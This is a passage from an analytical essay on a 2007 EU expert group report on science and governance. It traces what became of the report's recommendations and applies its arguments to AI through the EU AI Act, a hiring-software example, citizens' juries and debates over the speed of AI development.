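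In *What Was That Word?*, Völker and Guimarães Pereira (2021) found a similar pattern at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house scientific service, which set up a network on citizen engagement and deliberative democracy in 2018. They interviewed 25 of the centre's researchers and managers, and found that those who worked on citizen science mostly described citizens as suppliers of data. Volunteers could, for example, spot an invasive species in places that official inspectors did not cover. Early detection may decide whether the species can be eradicated, but this work gives volunteers no say over the research agenda.

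In 2018 the Commission proposed Horizon Europe, the programme for 2021 to 2027. The proposal mentioned RRI once and had no dedicated programme for science and society. National contact points for the existing programme launched a petition and researchers wrote to the journal *Science*, but the separate programme was not kept. Horizon Europe instead spreads citizen engagement across its other parts, including its "missions" on subjects such as cancer and climate adaptation. The 2013 paper had warned that broader questions could get lost in this kind of mainstreaming. In July 2025 the Commission proposed a €175 billion successor for 2028 to 2034, closely tied to a new European Competitiveness Fund. The group had criticised the race for competitiveness as a master narrative.

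The Commission has gone further outside research policy. Since 2022 it has convened panels of about 150 randomly selected citizens to advise it before it makes certain proposals, beginning with food waste. The panels are what the group calls invited participation, since the Commission chooses the subject.

### What became of four recommendations

Regulators usually ask whether a product works, whether it is safe and how it affects the environment. The group wanted to add a "fourth hurdle", a test of the product's claimed benefit to society. It pointed out that officials routinely estimated the costs of new regulations, and asked why nobody examined the benefits of new products in the same way. The EU has never adopted such a test for products in general.

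The group mentioned the rules on radiation as an exception but overlooked other partial precedents. EU rules of 1989 already required evidence that a food additive would benefit consumers. Under the REACH regulation on chemicals, which the EU adopted in December 2006, a company can get permission to use some very hazardous substances if the benefits to society outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. These rules show that a fourth hurdle is workable, at least for a limited class of products.

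EU rules on GM crops came closest to a new test of this kind. Directive 2015/412 lets a member state restrict the cultivation of an authorised GM crop for reasons such as land use, agricultural policy or social and economic effects. Seventeen countries and four regions soon used it. This fits the group's point that people may object to a crop for reasons other than safety. But a government's reasons must not conflict with the EU's environmental risk assessment, and nobody has to show that the crop is useful. The EU still settles the science first and considers political objections afterwards, which is the sequence the group had criticised. Years of deadlock between national governments are enough to explain the directive without any influence from the report.

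The group asked the Commission to revise its 2000 Communication so that precaution would apply to risk assessment too. Regulators would have to follow 17 measures, such as considering how people might misuse a product, or explain why they left any out. The Commission did not replace the Communication. In 2016 the member states' ministers called for precaution to be applied together with an "innovation principle", under which lawmakers consider how rules affect innovation.

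Gene editing has moved EU law further from the group's position. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made with newer gene-editing methods fell under the GM rules. The Commission proposed looser rules in 2023, and negotiators for Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal in December 2025. Under the deal, plants whose changes could also have arisen through conventional breeding would be exempt from most GM requirements, and member states could not ban their cultivation. The scientific argument for this is good, because the same genetic change should carry the same hazard however a breeder made it. But that argument doesn't address the group's questions about who owns the seed and what the plant is for. The deal does take purpose into account in one respect, by keeping herbicide-tolerant plants out of the lightly regulated category.

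**Plural and conditional advice.** The group wanted its proposal for alternative interpretations written into the terms of reference of every EU scientific committee. It hoped this would reduce pressure on dissenting members, but it did not want committees to invent disagreement. EU food law already had a limited version, which requires the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and a national body that disagree to resolve the difference or publish a joint document explaining it. The group asked for this rule to be fully enforced and extended beyond food.

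Stirling, who had developed the idea, took it to a wider scientific audience in *Nature* in 2010, but it did not become a general rule. EFSA did issue guidance in 2018 that told its experts to identify their uncertainties and, where possible, express the combined effect as a probability. This improves candour but covers only part of what the group wanted, because a probability shows how confident experts are in an answer but not how the answer would change if they had asked a different question.

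The report proposed a **Community Research Council**, which would have found groups of citizens with problems that research could address and put them in touch with suitable scientists. Representatives of civil society and independent scientists would have made up most of its board. The idea came from a British campaign of the early 1970s, and the group saw the council as a way to expand "science shops", which carry out research for local organisations. The EU did not create the council. Its Seventh Framework Programme paid for projects that joined researchers with civil society organisations, but these were temporary and gave the organisations no lasting control over a budget. In February 2007, a month before the report appeared, the EU launched the European Research Council, which funds projects that scientists judge to be excellent.

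### Three objections and the replies

Eva Lövbrand, Roger Pielke and Silke Beck used the group's report as their test case in a paper on the legitimacy of public deliberation. Pielke (2011), in *A Democracy Paradox in Studies of Science and Technology*, argues that STS scholars say expert decisions need public deliberation to be legitimate, yet usually make this claim on their own authority as experts, and that nobody had deliberated with the public about whether Europe should have more deliberation.

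The paper also found an inconsistency in the theory. Deliberative democrats generally hold that a decision is legitimate if the people it affects could accept it after a free and equal exchange of reasons. The group borrowed this ideal but also celebrated diversity and dissent. If agreement is not the test, something else has to make the outcome legitimate. Deliberation might do so by producing better decisions or more trust, but those are empirical claims, and the three authors thought it an open question whether STS had enough evidence for them.

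The charge about authority is easier to answer. The group could only advise, and it wrote that progress was "a matter for European democracy to resolve". It suggested that the European Parliament was probably the right body to oversee its proposed audits of regulators. On the theoretical point, some deliberative democrats, such as John Dryzek, ask only that people recognise each other's values as legitimate, not that they agree on an outcome. The demand for evidence still stands. The group proposed developing new procedures through small pilots, which would have been a sensible way to gather evidence, but it did not say what result would count as failure. Later STS work has become more self-critical. Chilvers and Kearnes (2019), for example, urge organisers to examine the assumptions and effects of their own exercises, which is good practice but does not provide a standard of legitimacy.

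Harry Collins and Robert Evans had raised a different problem in 2002, in "The Third Wave of Science Studies". They agreed that earlier scholars had been right to challenge official experts' monopoly, but those scholars had not said where participation in technical decisions should stop. Collins and Evans answered that it should stop where relevant expertise stops. The Cumbrian farmers deserved a hearing on technical questions because long experience had made them experts on sheep and fells, whether or not they had qualifications. Citizens without such experience had a right to take part in the political side of a decision, but not to help settle the facts.

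Wynne and Sheila Jasanoff, both later members of the 2007 group, replied to Collins and Evans in 2003. Wynne objected that they took for granted what a dispute is about. Somebody has to decide that before the dispute can be sorted into technical and political parts, and it is often what the public is contesting. Jasanoff argued that citizens take part to hold experts to account, which does not require expertise. Both replies work well for disputes like the one over GM crops, where people disagreed about the technology's purpose as well as its safety. They work less well for questions such as whether the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. It does not, and parents' experience of their own children could not have established the answer. The 2007 report has no clear rule for telling the two kinds of question apart, while Collins and Evans at least offered one.

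Joyce Tait, a specialist in life sciences governance at the University of Edinburgh, criticised upstream engagement in *EMBO Reports* in 2009. She thought policymakers had drawn the wrong lesson from GM crops. Very early in a technology's development, she argued, there are no products to examine and little evidence about benefits or harms, so people with strong ideological commitments can dominate the discussion. Their views may then close off options that later citizens would have wanted.

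Early public engagement can close off options, but GM crops are weak evidence of this danger. "GM Nation?" took place in 2003, years after the first authorisations, when both sides had already taken up their positions. Research funders also close off options when they choose projects without consulting anyone. The group wanted deliberation to continue as a technology developed, so that later participants could revise an early judgement. Early engagement worked in a modest British case. In 2008 a research council consulted members of the public about nanotechnology in medicine before it committed money or settled the terms of a funding call, and used their priorities to shape the call. Participants chose between possible uses of the technology and did not have to vote for or against nanotechnology as a whole.

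## The report's arguments applied to digital technology and AI

The group that Brian Wynne chaired, with Ulrike Felt as rapporteur, published its report in 2007, the year the first iPhone went on sale. Most of the report's examples came from biotechnology and nuclear power, but it also discussed computing in places. Its questions about purpose, benefit and urgency are general enough to ask about artificial intelligence.

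### Computing in the 2007 report

The group admired open-source software and "the WIKI movement", in which volunteers built up a body of knowledge without waiting for an institution to invite them. It was more sceptical of the idea, encouraged by the EU's eEurope programme, that the web would bring more citizens into policymaking. Felt and colleagues argued that the web would include some people and exclude others. They cited an article in *Science* by Tim Berners-Lee, whom they called the founder of the internet, though he invented the web. He had warned that users as well as engineers must do a great deal of background work before the technology functions. A democracy that relied on it would therefore depend on a "vulnerable, fragile and highly-stressed" system. Their warning concerned access and breakdown, and did not cover the possibility that online debate could go badly through harassment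 or fake accounts even when the technology worked.

Moore's law bothered the group because calling a man-made pattern a law suggested that nobody could escape the future it described. AI developers now speak of "scaling laws", which relate a model's error to its size, the amount of data it learns from and the computing power used to train it. These relations are based on measurements, but they describe what happens if somebody buys the computers, and people can still decide not to buy them.

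The group also used Microsoft's office software to illustrate the belief that only the first company to enter a market gains anything. It accepted that some markets work this way but denied that all innovation must. It listed "ambient intelligence", a term of the time for computers built into everyday surroundings, among the fields that depended on large promises. It also gave computer-controlled aviation as an example of a technology that no laboratory can fully test. A chatbot is even harder to test fully, because its users can ask it anything.

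### Felt's own research since then

Felt has often written about digital technology under her own name. Academia Europaea's *Ulrike Felt* lists a selection of her publications since 2015, and about a dozen of them are on subjects such as online health information, Vienna's smart-city plans, data centres and the EU's digital border systems.

Felt's 2023 article with Susanne Öchsner, Robin Rae and Ekaterina Osipova is about power and critique in the "co-creation" of a European health data infrastructure. In co-creation, future users work with designers while a product is still taking shape. This goes further than asking the public for an opinion and resembles the collective experimentation the group recommended. But it is usually also invited participation, because the users join a project whose purpose and funding others have already decided.

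Felt and Carsten Horn have also studied how Germany approves prescription apps. The German rules are a useful precedent for the group's "fourth hurdle" of social benefit. Before public health insurers pay for an app permanently, its maker must show that it improves patients' health or their care. An app without enough evidence can get a provisional listing, normally for a year, while its maker collects more. Regulators can evidently demand proof of benefit from software, but they do so here because the public is paying, and the test concerns patients rather than society as a whole.

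Since 2023 Felt has led a five-year project on what innovations leave behind. Her department's *Innovation Residues* (University of Vienna) defines these residues as things that stay with people long after production and consumption, and for longer than anyone considered when judging an innovation's worth. The project compares nuclear waste, microplastics and data waste in three European countries and the EU, according to the University of Vienna's *INNORES*. In *Residues that matter* (2025), Felt argues that governments increasingly pursue innovation as an "existential necessity", in the name of competitiveness, sovereignty and resilience. She also criticises existing approaches to responsible innovation for focusing on single, early interventions.

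That criticism shifts the emphasis of the 2007 report, which put more weight on early debate, but does not reverse its position. The group had warned against one-off events, and its list of measures for regulators included looking at a product's full life cycle. Still, a society that debates a technology only at the start will have little to say about the waste it leaves behind. Felt, Regen and colleagues took up the same theme in a 2026 conference panel, which asked what would change if people thought about innovation through its "left-behinds".

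AI appears in only one title in the selection, *Environmental Intelligence?! On the Consequences of Sidelining the Materiality of AI*, which *Harvard Data Science Review* published in October 2025. As the title indicates, the article is about the neglect of AI's material side. In the same issue, the philosopher Sabina Leonelli proposed "environmental intelligence" as a framework for directing AI towards sustainable development and the public interest. Felt's use of the phrase does not show that she accepts Leonelli's proposal. The 2007 report is not evidence of her views on AI either, since she wrote it with 13 other people about other technologies.

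### Similar arguments about AI

Several writers on AI have reached conclusions similar to the group's. They may not have taken them from the report, because these ideas have circulated in STS for decades.

Jack Stilgoe, an STS scholar at University College London, is the clearest example of someone applying arguments like the report's to AI. In "We need a Weizenbaum test for AI", published in *Science* in 2023, he proposed judging AI by its value to the public rather than by how well it imitates a person, as the Turing test does. A year later, also in *Science*, he recommended citizens' assemblies as a partial answer to AI's "democracy problem". The 2007 report cites earlier work by Stilgoe when it argues that the informal values of institutions matter more than the techniques of public engagement, and this is the only citation between the two that its text documents.

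"Talking AI into Being" (2022), by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, compares the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and hugely disruptive, but they described quite different futures for their societies. These differences suggest that the technology alone does not determine the outcome, which supports the group's view that a master narrative can make a choice look inevitable.

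In the Weizenbaum Institute interview *KI-Innovation beruht auf Commons, nicht Big Tech*, the researcher Sebastian Koth rejects the race for AI supremacy and argues that real innovation lies in decentralised infrastructure that serves the common good. He thinks science already shows how to do this. His approach resembles collective experimentation and has a similar weakness, since few public bodies can pay for the computing power that the largest models need. A commons may be better suited to adapting and checking models than to building the biggest ones. Karen Kastenhofer, a technology assessor in Vienna, came to the subject through genetic engineering, as Felt and Wynne's group did. In the Austrian Academy of Sciences interview *We have to see technology as an open question*, she puts the effects of AI and the climate crisis at the top of the agenda. She had learned from her research on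 the genetic engineering dispute that society sometimes needs more than expert opinion.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It bans some uses of AI, places detailed duties on those it classes as high-risk, and leaves most other software alone apart from some transparency rules. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the large systems behind chatbots.

The group complained that regulators asked only whether a product was safe. The EU's AI Act improves on this because it protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and some of its bans are based on judgements about a system's purpose. For example, employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces or voices, however accurate the software is, except for medical or safety reasons.

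The Act is closer to the older pattern for high-risk uses, where a developer has to control a product's risks but does not have to show that anyone needs it. The Commission must, however, consider how much good a new use is likely to do when deciding whether to add it to the high-risk list. A likely benefit can therefore spare a whole category of products from regulation without any developer having to prove it. The group had attacked a similar assumption in 2007, that the "mere advancement to market" of a product demonstrates its benefit to society.

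The Act also partly recognises that people can become subjects of an experiment. A company that tests a high-risk system on people in real conditions before selling it generally needs their informed consent, and they can withdraw. Once the product is on sale, an organisation that uses it to help make decisions about people only has to inform them. Developers must then monitor how the product performs and report serious incidents, which gives society some way to learn from the experiment.

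The Act largely excludes research that has not yet led to a product, so it offers no opportunity for the upstream deliberation that the group wanted. It also does little about AI's physical footprint, though most developers of general-purpose models must document how much energy their models use.

### A tool that screens job applicants

Recruitment software is on the high-risk list. The duties for such software were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late.

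Suppose a supermarket chain wants to buy software that ranks 20,000 job applications a year. The middle column of the table gives the main duties under the Act. The right-hand column shows what a test of social benefit and alternatives might add. Its contents are illustrative, and neither the group nor the Commission has proposed them.

| Subject | What the AI Act requires | What the wider test would add |
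|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The developer states what the tool is for and how to use it | The chain explains what is wrong with its present way of hiring |
| Harm | The developer assesses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and examines the data for bias | The review also covers wider effects, such as one product rejecting the same person at every shop in town |
| Benefit | The developer declares how accurate the tool is | The chain shows who gains, and whether it hires better people or only spends less time on hiring |
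| Alternatives | No comparison | The chain compares the tool with its present practice, a short work test and a simpler application form |
| People affected | Trained staff oversee the tool, and the chain informs applicants, who can ask for an explanation of certain adverse decisions | Applicants and employees help choose the criteria and can argue against buying the tool |
| After purchase | The developer monitors performance and reports serious incidents | The chain says in advance which results would make it stop |

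The additional questions could change the decision. The software might pass every check for bias and halve the recruiters' work, yet select people who perform no better than those who did well in a 20-minute work test. The Act would still allow the chain to use it, but under the wider test the chain would have to argue that saving recruiters' time was enough of a benefit. A reviewer might well agree, since cheaper hiring has some value.

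There are good objections to such a test. A small employer could not afford the study, and somebody would have to decide how much benefit is enough. Human recruiters are often biased too, but nobody asks them to prove their benefit to society, so testing only software might protect a worse procedure. Including current hiring practice among the alternatives deals with the last problem but not the first two.

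Other laws already contain parts of the right-hand column. EU data protection law requires an employer that plans risky processing of personal data to assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. In Germany, a works council must agree to a company's guidelines for selecting staff, and since 2021 the law has stated that this applies even when the company uses AI to help draw them up. These rules address questions of purpose more than the AI Act does, but they protect applicants and employees and do not address society at large.

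### Two citizens' juries

In 2019, two citizens' juries on AI considered almost the same case. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, organised them with a health research centre in Manchester. Each jury had 18 members and lasted five days. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues reported the results in "Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making" (2021).

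The jurors heard from expert witnesses and then compared three imaginary systems. The more accurate a system was, the less it could explain its decisions. The jurors had to choose between them in four situations: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and deciding which offenders should enter a rehabilitation scheme.

In the two medical cases, the jurors preferred accuracy to an explanation because a correct decision could save a life. For jobs and criminal justice, they valued an explanation at least as highly as accuracy because it could help rejected people improve their chances next time and made bias easier to find. The group had described public unease as selective, and these jurors were also selective, wanting different things from AI depending on where it was used.

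The juries had some effect on policy. The regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, used the findings in their 2020 guidance on explaining AI decisions, where they advise organisations to fit the explanation to the context. The guidance is not binding, and 36 people cannot represent a country. But unlike many such exercises, the juries had a sponsor with a decision to make.

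The juries also illustrate the group's warning about invited participation. The organisers had framed the issue as a trade-off between accuracy and explanation, so they asked jurors to choose among systems, not to consider whether an employer should rank people by software at all. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputed the trade-off itself in the same year, arguing that models people can understand are often as accurate as opaque ones, particularly for the kind of structured records that employers and courts keep. If she is right, better system design could have made some of the jurors' choices between accuracy and explanation unnecessary.

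### Does the public know too little about AI?

The deficit model is as tempting to apply to AI as it was to GM crops, because developers know their systems well and many of them are more enthusiastic than the public.

In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, surveyed its own staff and American adults, and published the results in "The AI expectations gap" (October 2026). The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do but disagreed about its future. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public.

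The public was mostly right about what the technology can do now, which counts against ignorance as the explanation for the gap. A defender of the deficit model could reasonably answer that the relevant knowledge is about the speed of progress, which staff watch every day, and the staff's forecast may prove correct. But staff also work for a company whose value depends on that forecast, and people who expect a great deal from AI are more likely to take a job there. The survey can't separate these explanations.

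The survey also measured what people expect of AI, not whether they accept it. Somebody who thinks that AI will soon make great discoveries may welcome or dread the prospect, and somebody who doubts it may still use a chatbot every day. Persuading the other 61% that AI will win Nobel prizes would therefore not necessarily make them happier about it. The survey weakens one version of the deficit model, in which the public does not know what AI can do, but it leaves open how far knowledge affects support.

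### When deliberation is too slow

The best argument against applying the group's ideas to AI is that AI is advancing too quickly for public deliberation to keep up. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts, in hours of a skilled person's work. In "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (November 2026), it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its mostly software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set. At that rate the length grows roughly tenfold in a year, which leaves little time to recruit a citizens' panel, hear witnesses, write a report and get an answer from a minister.

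Some hazards also need technical assessment first. People with the right expertise must test whether a model can break into a hospital's computers or give useful help to somebody making a biological weapon. A citizens' panel could not find this out by discussion, and a wrong answer could be disastrous. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them for such dangers. The group never proposed to replace this kind of work, but its report has little advice for a regulator who must act within weeks.

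METR's figures measure abilities, but some questions about AI stay relevant as abilities improve. A test of what a model can do may be obsolete in months. The jurors' reasons for wanting explanations in hiring, however, are as good now as they were in 2019, and would remain so even if the software became ten times better. Governments can debate such questions at an ordinary pace while specialists deal with the urgent ones.

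The group would also reply that urgency is itself a claim to examine. It wrote of a "tyranny of urgency" in innovation policy, and observed that officials treated any possible loss of competitiveness as almost a "state of emergency" that justified setting aside slower democratic procedures. People draw opposite conclusions from the speed of AI development. Some want to build faster so that a rival doesn't get there first, and others want to stop until safeguards catch up. Measuring that speed cannot settle the disagreement, because each side also relies on assumptions about who the rivals are, what they would do, and what would be lost by waiting.

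Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage" (2018) that talk of a race could also tempt developers to cut corners on safety and make cooperation between countries harder, even if no race were under way. By 2026 the competition is plainly real, but their argument still gives governments reason to ask for evidence before accepting that they need to hurry.

When the evidence is good, a government can act first and deliberate afterwards, if the decision expires. It could restrict or permit a powerful model for six months on technical advice, publish its reasons, and hold a wider debate before renewing the decision. This would fit the group's view that deliberation should be repeated as a technology develops. It would not help once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, because the government could not recall the copies.
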